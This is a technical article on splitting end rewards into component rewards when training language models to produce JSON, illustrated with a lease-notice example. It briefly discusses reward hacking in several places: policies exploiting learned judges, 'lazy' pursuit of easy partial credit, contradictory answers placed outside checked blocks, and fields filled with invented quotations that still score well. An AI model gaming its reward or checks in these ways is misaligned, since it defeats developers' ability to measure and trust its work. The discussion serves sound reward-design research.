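# Splitting a final-answer reward into checkable parts when training language models to produce structured outputs

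## Structured outputs and how reinforcement learning scores them

A structured output is a response from a language model that has named parts in a fixed format, so that a program can read it. The format is usually JSON, which represents data as name-value pairs inside braces. A model can learn to produce such outputs through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-reward responses more likely. The reward may be an end reward, which is a single score for the final answer alone, or it may combine several component rewards, each for one part or property of the output. The difference matters because a structured output can be partly correct.

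The developer sets the format in a schema, which specifies the fields that must appear, the type of value each field holds and the values it may take. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide describes a feature that makes a model's response follow a schema, so that it cannot omit a required key or use a value outside the permitted list. The guarantee covers only form, and a safety refusal or a reply that hits its length limit may still not match the schema. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON. Nearly all the responses fitted their schemas, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on text passages, and the best score on meeting transcripts was 23.7%. In one example, the source supports "country music artist" but the response has "American country music artist", which any schema validator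 will accept. They switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, so the figures probably understate what the same models can do, but the gap between valid and correct responses is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

Structured outputs are useful when another program will process the result or a person wants to check it. In question answering with citations, the output contains the answer and the text that supports it. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write either a block of key sentences from the supplied passages or a block warning that the passages are insufficient, and then an answer. In database work, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common reward for this task, which runs the model's query and a reference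 query and gives 1 if the results are equal. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) also has the model propose which tables and columns it needs, and scores that list against the smallest set that the reference query uses.

In a tool call, the model names a function and supplies its arguments, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) scores the function name, the parameter names and the parameter values separately. In fact checking, *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) has models return a verdict on a claim with a list of evidence identifiers. The model can decline to judge the claim by answering "not enough info". The warning block in *GRACE* also lets the model decline, as does the empty list of calls that *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) rewards when no tool fits the request. These options add a new kind of error, since the model can decline when it shouldn't.

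### Five answers to a question about a lease

For example, a tenant might ask a model, "What notice period ends the lease?" The model also receives six passages, P1 to P6. P2 reads, "Either party may end this lease by giving 30 days' written notice." P5 is a later amendment: "This amendment replaces 30 days with 60 days in the notice clause." The other four cover the parties, the deposit, repairs and parking. The gold labels, the references a check uses to score an output, are the evidence set {P2, P5} and the answer "60 days". The set includes both passages because P5 makes no sense without the clause it amends.

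The schema asks for four fields: a true-or-false flag called answerable, a list of passage identifiers called evidence, a list of quotes, and an answer, which may be empty (null in JSON) if the model declines. A fully correct output looks like this:

```json
{
  "answerable": true,
  "evidence": ["P2", "P5"],
  "quotes": [
    "Either party may end this lease by giving 30 days' written notice.",
    "This amendment replaces 30 days with 60 days in the notice clause."
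  ],
  "answer": "60 days"
}
```

That is output C of the five below.

| Output | Parses as JSON | answerable | evidence | quotes | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | true | P2, P5 | accurate, from P2 and P5 | 60 days |
| B | yes | true | P2 | accurate, from P2 | 30 days |
| C | yes | true | P2, P5 | accurate, from P2 and P5 | 60 days |
| D | yes | true | P1, P4 | accurate, from P1 and P4 | 60 days |
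| E | yes | false | none | none | null |

Output A has the same content as C but lacks the final closing brace. A person would hardly notice the omission, but it prevents a program that expects JSON from reading any of the content.

B is the answer a reader might give after stopping at the first relevant clause, P2. It quotes and reports P2 accurately, but a tenant who relied on it would give notice a month late. D is correct, but it cites the passages on the parties' names and on repairs, so nobody could confirm the answer from them. He and colleagues designed their evidence reward partly to discourage answers that are correct by chance. E declines a question that the passages do answer. Zhao and colleagues worry more about confident answers that the passages cannot support, but a model can learn when to decline only if the reward penalizes both errors.

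### What makes a reward verifiable

A check is the program or model that computes a reward. It is verifiable when its result follows from a rule, a reference answer or a source text. The lease question allows all three kinds. One check can apply the rules of JSON to test whether A parses, another can compare "30 days" with the gold label to test whether the answer is right, and a third can search passage P2 for B's quote to test whether it is accurate.

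The older practice was to train a separate reward model on pairs of responses that people had ranked, and then train the language model to score well with it (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing the reward model with a function that matches answers or tests constraints. Such a function can compare numbers within a tolerance, check textual or symbolic equivalence, run software tests, or validate structured output (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025, *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*).

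The main argument for verifiable checks is that heavy training teaches a policy to exploit flaws in a learned judge. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its reasoning model on two rule-based rewards, one for accuracy and one for format, added with equal weight. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without an improvement in the result it was meant to measure. It did use reward models for general conversation, which rules could not score, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training with them could lead to hacking.

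A verifiable check gives consistent results, but they can still be wrong if the rule or the label is flawed. In one of Singh and colleagues' records, the gold label for a film director's nationality is "American", so a model that writes "United States" scores zero on that value under exact matching. They also estimated that about 3% of their text records still contained errors after people and a language model had reviewed them. He and colleagues filtered their fact-checking data more strictly, keeping only the claims on which GPT-4o, given the evidence, reproduced both the gold verdict and the gold evidence exactly. This removed about 30% of the samples, including bad labels and presumably some hard but sound questions.

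### How GRPO turns rewards into changes in the model

Reinforcement learning treats the model being trained as a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The policy generates an output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training shifts these probabilities after each reward, which requires a rule for the direction and size of the shift.

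Most of the work on structured outputs uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. (The initials have drifted. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, who train a model to write recipes in JSON, expand them as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization", with the same formula for the advantage.) For each prompt the trainer samples a group of outputs, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. It scores each one and computes an advantage:

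advantage = (reward of the output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training step then raises the probability of tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in outputs with a negative one. The change is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. To keep the steps small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value in a single update, and a penalty applies when the model drifts away from a fixed reference copy of itself.

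Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the earlier standard method, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict how much reward to expect. The value model is often about as large as the policy. GRPO doesn't need one because it uses the group's average reward as the estimate. When Hu and Wu trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card, this reduced peak memory from 22.8 to 14.2 gigabytes.

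Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first output gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. Rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would produce the same advantages. GRPO scores each output only relative to the others in its group, so a mediocre output in a poor group can get as large an advantage as a perfect one.

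If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, calculate how often this happens when a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, all G outputs in a group earn the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard question with p = 0.05 and groups of 16, about 44% of groups provide no training signal.

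The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of producing larger advantages for questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. If only one of sixteen outputs is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas if eight are correct, each correct output gets 1.

The most important detail for structured outputs is that standard GRPO computes one advantage per output and applies it to every token. *SERL-SQL* (2026) calls this coarse, since the tokens that determine whether a query works get the same advantage as the reasoning before them and the formatting around them. In the lease example, D's advantage applies equally to the correct "60" in its answer and the incorrect "P1" in its evidence list. If D scores above its group's average, the policy becomes more likely to write both.

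Training can still make progress because the updates accumulate over many groups. They raise the probability of a token choice that appears in good and bad outputs alike about as often as they lower it, while a choice that usually accompanies a high reward becomes more likely. This works only if the reward varies with what the developer cares about. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution and basing each token's credit on the scores for its own step and later ones. That requires a model that can judge steps, and the single shared advantage remains the usual method.

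### The component rewards

C and D give the same answer, so a reward for the answer alone cannot separate them, a weakness that *OpenFC* (2026) reports in fact checking, where different searches that reach one verdict earn identical credit. The remedy under study here is to keep the reward for the answer, which compares the answer field with "60 days", and to set four component rewards beside it:

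- The schema validity reward depends on whether the output parses and has the required fields, types and permitted values.
- The selection accuracy reward measures how well the passages in the evidence field match {P2, P5}.
- The faithfulness reward depends on whether the cited text supports the answer, whether or not the answer is true.
- The answerability reward compares the answerable flag with whether the six passages are in fact enough to answer the question.

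GRPO takes one number per output, so a developer with five scores must either add them before normalising or normalise each separately and then combine the results.

Published systems divide the output in similar ways but seldom use the same names for the parts. He and colleagues give separate rewards for format, evidence and verdict. Zhao and colleagues reward the format, then the choice between citing evidence and issuing a warning, and then the content. Singh and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the overlap in words between a value and its gold label, so an output could score well on faithfulness while citing passages unrelated to its answer, as D does.

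## Deciding whether a single end reward is too coarse

An end reward can be too coarse because it is sparse or because it is ambiguous. It is sparse when most groups of sampled outputs contain no success, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. It is ambiguous when outputs with different faults earn the same score, so GRPO can still compare outputs but cannot distinguish those faults. Arguments for component rewards often don't separate the two problems. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, object to scoring a database query only as right or wrong, both because correct queries are infrequent and because queries with "varying degrees of correctness" get the same feedback. A developer can fix sparsity in several ways without splitting the reward, but can fix ambiguity only by making the reward depend on something it previously ignored.

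### Sparse rewards

Some answers are right only if every part of the output is right. A SQL query, for example, may need the right tables, columns, join condition, filter and grouping. If a model gets each of these five parts right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right 0.8^5 ≈ 33% of the time. If it gets each part right 50% of the time, it gets all five right only 0.5^5 ≈ 3% of the time, so it almost never receives the reward.

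The formula for uniform groups, which is q^8 + (1 − q)^8 for a group of eight and a success rate of q, then gives:

| Success rate of each part | All five right (q) | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 2% |
| 80% | 33% | 4% |
| 70% | 17% | 23% |
| 60% | 8% | 52% |
| 50% | 3% | 78% |

The loss of training signal is mild until accuracy per part falls below about 80%, and then it grows quickly. Larger groups help but take more compute. When the chance that an output earns the end reward is q = 0.031, all outputs in a group of 16 still get the same reward about 60% of the time. For groups of 64, this happens about 13% of the time.

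In practice, parts seldom fail independently. A model that picks the wrong table will usually pick the wrong columns too, so the joint success rate tends to be higher than the product of the parts' success rates. However, Mahrooghi and colleagues state the formula for a single prompt, and an average q can hide large differences between prompts. If a model always solves a third of its prompts and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 33%, but every group is uniform.

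Their own remedy keeps the single reward but uses a small second model to predict which questions will produce varied rewards, and concentrates training on those. On a large set of mathematics problems, five models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) works on the prompts where every output fails. It briefly trains a small temporary add-on to the model on the reference solutions, samples those prompts again with the add-on attached, and puts any successful outputs back into the group. This made about 43% of the all-failure groups usable and raised scores by an average of 3.8 points across 16 comparisons. Both experiments used mathematics problems with a single answer to check, so they show that sparse rewards can be remedied without splitting the reward into parts, but they cannot show what happens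 to the other fields of a record.

### Ambiguous rewards

In the lease example, the end reward is 1 if a program can read the answer field and finds "60 days" there, and 0 otherwise. If A to E form one group, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

| Output | Fault | End reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | missing closing brace | 0 | −0.82 |
| B | missed the amendment | 0 | −0.82 |
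| C | none | 1 | +1.22 |
| D | irrelevant citations | 1 | +1.22 |
| E | declined an answerable question | 0 | −0.82 |

The rewards in this group have plenty of variance, but the update is still poor. A and C contain almost the same tokens, yet the update lowers the probability of A's and raises the probability of C's. Some of that damage will average out over many groups, since outputs containing "60 days" are usually rewarded. Sampling more groups won't correct D's fault, because D always gets the same reward as C.

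*V-Rubrics* (2026) describes the same problem in questions about images, where one number covers an invented chart value, an omitted constraint and an inconsistent inference. In an SQL example from Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues, a query that joins its tables correctly but filters on "Female" where the database stores "F" earns 0, as does a query the model made up entirely.

They also define a way to measure ambiguity, which they call reward error sensitivity:

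sensitivity = | average reward of outputs with the fault − average reward of outputs without it |

If the sensitivity is zero, outputs with and without the fault receive the same advantage on average, so training does not systematically discourage it. The fault may still become rarer if it tends to accompany something that does affect the reward. A simulation tested this with a policy that had only two adjustable error rates, which is much simpler than a language model but isolates the effect. Filter errors, which usually changed the query's result, fell from 30% to 0.4% under a reward for the result alone. Join errors that never changed the result were still at their initial 20% after 2,000 steps. When 30% of the join errors did change the result, the join error rate fell, but more slowly than when the reward also included a check on joins. By step 500 it was 5.4%, compared with 2.1% with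 the check.

A developer might try to fix the problem with D by giving a reward of 1 only when every field is right. C would then get an advantage of +2 and the other four −0.5 each. This separates C from D, but D now gets the same score as a wrong answer and a refusal, and the reward is sparser. With any single right-or-wrong score, requiring more parts to be right detects more faults but makes the reward harder to earn.

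### The *SEVA* experiment

*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) compared an end reward with component rewards on a structured output much like the lease record. Its model checks whether a source document supports a claim and returns JSON with a list that pairs spans of the claim with spans of the source, a chain of reasoning steps, a label (attributable or not attributable) and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the label is "not attributable", the JSON also includes one of six error types and a suggested correction. For example, given the claim "60% of participants significantly improved" and a source that reports improvement in 60% of subjects, the trained model marks "significantly" as absent from the source and suggests removing it.

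They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples that GPT-4o-mini had annotated. At that point 72% of its outputs had the required format. They then ran 350 steps of GRPO in groups of eight, once with a binary reward for the label and once with a weighted sum of five components:

| Component | Weight | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | valid and complete JSON |
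| Alignment | 0.30 | non-empty spans within length limits, and a permitted status for each pair |
| Reasoning chain | 0.30 | a permitted judgment at each step, text of a minimum length, and a bonus for up to three steps |
| Label | 0.15 | a match with the gold label |
| Diagnosis | 0.15 | no named error if the claim is supported; otherwise a listed error type and a correction of at least ten characters |

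A further term adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the label is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong.

The binary run stalled. Yuan and colleagues give only bounds for it: F1 below 65, an alignment score below 0.92 and about 72% valid format, all roughly where the fine-tuned model began. (F1 combines precision and recall, here averaged over the two labels.) With the component rewards, F1 on 1,590 test claims rose from 64.9 to 69.0, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 6 points for the gain. The alignment score rose from 0.917 to 0.997 and valid format to 100%. Their account of the difference rests on how each reward ranks four kinds of output:

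| Output | Component reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, good reasoning | about 1.13 | 1 |
| Wrong label, good reasoning | about 0.63 | 0 |
| Correct label, poor reasoning | about 0.28 | 1 |
| Unparseable | 0 | 0 |

The scoring rules in the appendix for "good reasoning" check only whether the alignment and reasoning fields contain text of suitable length and permitted values. They don't compare quoted spans with the source document, so an output with invented quotations could earn full marks on both fields. The 0.997 is therefore evidence that the model fills in the fields, but it doesn't establish that the model grounds its judgments any better. Under the same rules, a wrong verdict with every field filled in earns more than twice as much as a correct verdict with little supporting text.

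The F1 gain is more reliable because F1 compares the model's labels with gold labels, but the gain came entirely from unsupported claims. The model wrongly accepted 25.4% of these, down from 38.5%. It also wrongly rejected 35.9% of supported claims, up from 31.8%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this shift toward rejection to the diagnosis component, whose scoring gives the model more ways to earn reward when it rejects a claim.

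### Whether vanishing advantages explain the stall

Yuan and colleagues call the failure of the binary run "advantage collapse". In their explanation, most rewards in a group are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are near zero, the advantages shrink towards zero and the gradient disappears. They add that a binary reward will cause the same failure for any output with several required components.

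The paper's own numbers don't support the claimed collapse in advantages. At its initial success rate of about q = 0.37, only 2.5% of groups of eight are all successes or all failures. In every other group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages large. A lone success among eight gets +2.65, and every output in a mixed group has an advantage of at least about 0.38 in magnitude. The paper illustrates the collapse with a group of two successes and six failures, giving advantages of about ±0.04, but the formula gives +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

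The 37% average success rate could include some uniform groups, from prompts that the model always or never solves, but not enough to remove the training signal. Suppose the model always labels some claims correctly and always gets the others wrong, while format failures occur at random. To succeed 37% of the time overall, it would have to label about half the claims correctly, and nearly all the groups for those claims would mix successes with format failures. Almost half of all groups would therefore still provide a signal. Groups may have become more uniform late in training, but that can't explain why training achieved so little in the first hundred steps.

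The training logs are another reason for doubt. The advantages for the binary run range from −0.15 to +0.12 at the start, which no group of eight with mixed rewards can produce under the stated formula. The component run starts at ±2.47, the largest value a group of eight can produce if the program divides by the sample standard deviation. Either the two logs record different quantities, or the binary run did not normalise its rewards as described.

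Ambiguity is a better explanation for part of the result. A reward for the label alone gives the model no reason to fill in its alignments, so it makes sense that the alignment score didn't change. But ambiguity doesn't explain why F1 didn't improve, because the binary reward separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly. Format should also have improved, because unparseable outputs always scored 0 while the rest averaged about 0.51. One of the paper's examples suggests a possible explanation for the format result. It shows an output with only a label and a confidence, which the paper counts as a format error even though it is valid JSON. If many of the format errors looked like that, and the binary check accepted them, the reward would have been ambiguous about format too. However, the paper says that all format errors scored 0, and this explanation still wouldn't account for F1.

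The component reward clearly worked better in this experiment. It is unclear why the binary run failed so completely, and an error in the run is at least as likely an explanation as a general law about structured outputs. Yuan and colleagues also show that summing components keeps the reward variance above zero as long as one component varies and the others don't cancel it. This result is sound but modest, because if only format varies within a group, the update teaches only format.

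### The case for a simple reward

Text-to-SQL provides the best evidence for not splitting the reward. Pourreza and colleagues rewarded six things: a correct execution result, a language model's grade for queries that failed, valid syntax, overlap with the reference query's tables and columns, overlap in pairs of adjacent tokens, and the output format. They report that these partial rewards worked better than rewarding execution accuracy alone. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, used a much simpler scale: 1 for the correct result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns something else, and 0 for one that doesn't run.

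To compare their simple reward with the one in *Reasoning-SQL*, Yao and colleagues retrained from the same 14-billion-parameter base model on the training questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. The model trained with the simple reward scored 2.28 points higher on BIRD's development questions, 5.77 higher on the Spider benchmark and 2.07 higher on a variant of Spider that requires domain knowledge. However, the two teams also filtered the training questions differently, and the *Reasoning-SQL* scores, copied from that paper, may include an extra step for selecting tables and columns. Yao and colleagues also tried finer-grained rewards and saw "lazy" behaviour, in which models settled for easy short-term reward, but they give no figures. Their largest model reached 71.83% on BIRD's test set. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a Databricks model of the same size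 later reached 73.56%, again with simple verifiable rewards.

These results are persuasive for SQL, but the conditions were favourable. The 14-billion-parameter base model already answered 61.5% of the BIRD development questions correctly before any reinforcement learning, although *Progress-SQL* (2026) calls the execution reward "highly sparse". At that rate, if every question were equally hard, fewer than one in a thousand groups of sixteen answers would be all correct or all wrong. Yao and colleagues also screened their synthetic questions, keeping only those that an earlier model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. Adding the unscreened questions lowered BIRD accuracy from 64.9% to 64.6%, while adding the screened ones raised it to 66.5%.

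The 0.1 reward for a runnable query matters more than its size suggests. In a group with no correct query, if half the queries run and half don't, normalisation turns 0.1 and 0 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half the queries are correct and half don't run. The simple reward therefore already includes a small validity component, which alone determines the advantages when no query in the group is correct.

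The task itself is the other favourable condition, because a SQL result depends on nearly the whole query and a wrong table or filter usually changes it. Faults that leave the result unchanged, such as an unnecessary join, tend to slow the query rather than make it wrong. A record with a separate evidence field is different because D can write "60 days" next to any citation, right or wrong. Success with an execution reward is therefore little reason to expect an answer-only reward to teach a model to cite the right clauses.

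*Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) helps reconcile the SQL results. It compared a binary reward with a graded one on models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. The graded reward compares the returned table with the correct one by cell values and number of rows, so a query that returns the right rows plus an unwanted column gets partial credit instead of nothing. Small models needed the graded reward, while larger ones did well with the binary one, and no reward was best for all of them. This pattern is consistent with sparse reward being the problem, since small models produce fewer perfect queries. The graded reward still scores the final result, so a developer whose only problem is sparse reward can refine the end reward without inspecting the parts.

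### Comparisons on reasoning tasks

None of the SQL comparisons isolates the effect of splitting the reward, because the component rewards also add new information. *Rubric as Reward* comes closer. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems under five reward conditions, with up to five criteria. Programs check the answer, the format and, using the solver Z3, the validity of each reasoning step. The other two criteria, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, require judgment. The best condition used only the machine-checked criteria and reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline. Scoring those signals as explicit, separately weighted criteria also beat combining them into a single composite, which suggests that the structure of the reward matters apart from its content.

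The test had only 166 problems, so 6.6 points amounts to eleven more correct answers, and much of that difference could be due to chance. The more useful finding may be that training improved the machine-checked criteria while the ones that needed judgment got worse, and that conditions with almost the same accuracy differed widely in the quality of their reasoning. An evaluation that tracks only accuracy would miss this, as an end reward does, because both check only the final answer.

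*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) tested component rewards on assessing the risk of bias in medical trials. Reviewers do this by following published guidelines that define the criteria and how individual decisions lead to a final label, so a program can check a model's intermediate decisions against the guidelines. Rewarding these decisions gave an F1 6.5% higher than rewarding only the verifiable outcome, and the decisions agreed with the final labels much more often. This supports component rewards better than *SEVA* does, because the checks test whether each step is correct and not just whether the model has filled it in. The task also suits the method unusually well, because few tasks have an official rulebook that links the steps to the answer.

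### What to measure before splitting the reward

Before training, a developer can find out which problem is present by sampling the starting model's outputs on a few hundred prompts and scoring every part of each output as well as the final answer. The sampling uses the group size and temperature planned for training.

The success rate of each part shows which parts cause the most failures. If four parts succeed 95% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, a component reward for the weak part may help, but so may some supervised examples of it. If the joint success rate is well above the product of the separate rates, the parts tend to fail together, and improving one may fix several.

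The developer should count all-success and all-failure groups separately and directly, instead of estimating them from the average success rate, which doesn't show how many prompts the model always or never solves. All-success groups call for harder prompts, or for no further training if only the final answer matters. Many all-failure groups indicate that the reward is sparse, and then easier prompts, a better starting model or a graded end reward are worth trying before splitting the reward.

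The mix of faults among the failures also matters. If nearly all of them have the same fault, a low end reward is hardly ambiguous. If a third are broken JSON, a third are wrong answers and a third are refusals, the same low score can mean any of three problems, each needing a different correction. Sorting the failures can take little compute. In the published SQL data that Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues reanalysed, checks against the database alone caught 45% to 60% of the semantic errors, at about 30 milliseconds per query and without calling a language model.

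Successful outputs need the same inspection as failures, because some, like D, succeed with the wrong evidence set. The sensitivity measure covers both. Among the five lease outputs, the average end reward is 0 for the one that fails to parse and 0.5 for the rest, a gap of 0.5. The average is 0.33 for outputs with the wrong evidence set (B, D and E) and 0.5 for A and C, a gap of 0.17. Five hand-picked outputs prove nothing about a real model, but a similar result on a few hundred prompts would mean that the end reward already discourages broken JSON but discourages bad citations much less.

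## Checking schema validity

The schema check runs first because every other component reward reads values from the record. It tests whether a program can use the model's raw response. For the lease record, it extracts and parses the object, then checks the field names, the types and permitted values, and the rules that connect one field with another. The pseudocode below assumes that the model writes the record inside a marked answer block, possibly after some reasoning.

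```
function schema_check(response):
    blocks = all answer blocks in response
    if count(blocks) != 1 or any text follows the block:
        return 0, "extraction"

    record = parse_json(blocks[0])      # strict: no repairs, no repeated keys
    if parsing failed or record is not an object:
        return 0, "parsing"

    if keys(record) != {answerable, evidence, quotes, answer}:
        return 0.25, "fields"

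    if answerable is not true or false
       or evidence is not a list of distinct items from {P1, ..., P6}
       or quotes is not a list of strings
       or answer is neither a string nor null:
        return 0.5, "types and values"

    if answerable is true and (answer, evidence or quotes is empty):
        return 0.5, "cross-field"
    if answerable is false and (answer, evidence or quotes is not empty):
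        return 0.5, "cross-field"

    return 1, "passed"
```

Output A passes extraction because its answer block is complete. The parser reaches the end of the block without finding the closing brace, so A scores 0 and the log records "parsing". The check does not evaluate A's fields, which are all correct. The other four outputs score 1. With this reward alone, A gets an advantage of −2 and the others get +0.5 each, including the outputs with the wrong answer, the irrelevant citations and the refusal.

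An output should score zero for validity only if the program that will use the record would reject it too. Hu and Wu report that when their trained model failed, it tended to fail in repairable ways, such as omitting a closing brace. If the production code repairs missing braces, the check should make the same repair. A parser can also accept too much. Python's standard JSON parser allows a repeated key and keeps the last value, so a record that gives the answer first as "30 days" and then as "60 days" would pass as "60 days".

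The extraction rule matters because a model can put text outside the part of the output that is checked. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies its schema reward only to the contents of the answer block. A separate reward therefore requires exactly one reasoning block followed by exactly one answer block, with nothing but whitespace around them. Without this requirement, a model could add a second, contradictory answer after the answer block without losing any reward.

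Shortcuts in the later steps let malformed output through. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, test the layout with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. The pattern looks for the reasoning and answer tags and cannot tell whether the text between the answer tags is JSON, so A would pass. (Their second reward does parse the object.) Hu and Wu's structure reward pays 1 if every required key name appears anywhere in the response, so even a sentence listing the four names would earn it. Here is how three versions of the check score some responses to the lease question:

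| Response | Graded check above | Pass or fail | Key names anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An empty object, {} | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C, with evidence written as the string "P2, P5" | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, D or E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Binary or graded scores

A binary score rewards only a record that passes the whole schema. This matches production, where a program can either use the record or not, and it leaves no partial credit to exploit. Its weakness is sparsity, but only if the starting model often fails. *SEVA* (Yuan and colleagues) started from a model whose output format was valid 72% of the time. At that rate, only about 7% of groups of eight would all pass or all fail.

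The best evidence for grading comes from much harder schemas. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SchemaBench, a benchmark built from about 40,000 JSON schemas collected from GitHub and a public schema store, with 3,746 held out for testing. The schemas have an average depth of about 17, and some tasks add rules in plain language or strings full of characters that need escaping. GPT-4o succeeded on 61.1% of the test tasks and Llama 3.2 3B on 28.5%. In a breakdown of failures on part of the benchmark, 8% of GPT-4o's outputs didn't parse, against 23% for the Llama model and 36% for MiniCPM-3 4B.

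Lu and colleagues could not obtain enough correct outputs for such schemas to train on by imitation, so they used reinforcement learning. Their binary reward comes from parsing the output and running a standard schema validator. Their graded reward is the proportion of tokens that are correct. If parsing fails, the graded check splits the text at the error, pads it and checks the rest. After 10,000 samples, the binary reward had raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.5% to 31.2%, and the graded reward had raised it to 35.6%. Having the model reason about each field in JSON comments, which the validator ignored, before filling it in helped more, and the score reached 44.9%. The full method eventually reached 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for supervised fine-tuning.

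These gains are large, but most of the tasks let the model invent the content, so the scores measure almost nothing but form. Transfer to real tool calls was uneven. On a tool-calling benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 70.1%, compared with 52.7% from supervised fine-tuning, but the smaller model scored 57.0%, compared with 64.1% from supervised fine-tuning. A token ratio also works poorly for the lease record. A's only fault is its last token, so it would score just below C, even though a program can read C but not A.

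Other designs give partial credit. Hu and colleagues assign 1 to a complete record, 0.5 to valid JSON with missing keys or wrong types, and 0 to anything else. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses Jaccard overlap, the number of keys the output shares with the schema divided by the number that appear in either. An output with three of the four lease fields and one invented field would get 3/5.

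Any partial credit gives the model an easy way to earn reward. Normalisation can magnify that reward, as with the 0.1 for a runnable SQL query, so an empty object would get an advantage of +2 if the other four outputs in its group didn't parse. *SO-Bench* (2025) avoids this by basing its reward on the share of fields that match the reference, multiplied by 1.0 if the output fits the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. An object with no correct fields therefore earns nothing. For a schema as small as the lease record's, most models will produce enough valid outputs for a binary score to work, and it is more useful to log the stages than to reward them.

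### What training on form teaches

Hu and Wu's *RL-Struct* shows most directly what each part of a schema reward does. In training their recipe model, they gave weights of 1.0 to parsing, 1.0 to the key names, 0.5 to Markdown formatting, 0.5 to content and 0.1 to length. They then removed three of the five rewards, one at a time:

| Reward removed | JSON validity | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
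|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Parsing | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Key names | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Markdown formatting | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Parsing and completeness are separate skills. Without the reward for key names, the model still wrote valid JSON but left out required fields such as the recipe's steps. The structural accuracy measure also has a problem. In the second row it was 85.2% when only 68.3% of the outputs parsed, so at least 16.9% of all outputs counted as structurally accurate although they did not parse. Content accuracy barely changed in any of the runs, but Hu and Wu did not try removing the content reward.

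They also found that the model learned syntax before content. The parsing reward rose quickly over the first 100 steps, and content then improved more gradually until training ended at step 250. They call this an "emergent curriculum" because nobody scheduled it. However, the reward weights favoured this order, since parsing and key names each counted twice as much as content. Syntax is also easier to learn because the same braces and keys recur in every recipe.

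The experiment was small, with about 500 training samples. The outside baselines included GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which were old by then and had not been trained on the task. A fairer comparison is with supervised fine-tuning of the same model, which reached 65.4% structural accuracy. Hu and Wu acknowledge that the model may need retraining for an entirely new schema.

*Think Inside the JSON* supports weaker conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward that averages two numbers: the fraction of fields whose values match the reference, and the ratio of the shorter object's length to the longer's when the output is compared with the reference. An output of the right length with every value wrong therefore earns 0.5. The trained model filled in an average of 62.4% of fields correctly over about 6,500 test rows, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash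 and 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But neither of those models had been trained on the task, and Agarwal and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning on their model after the reinforcement learning. They did not test the stages or the rewards separately, so it is unclear how much the schema reward contributed.

### Forcing valid syntax with constrained decoding

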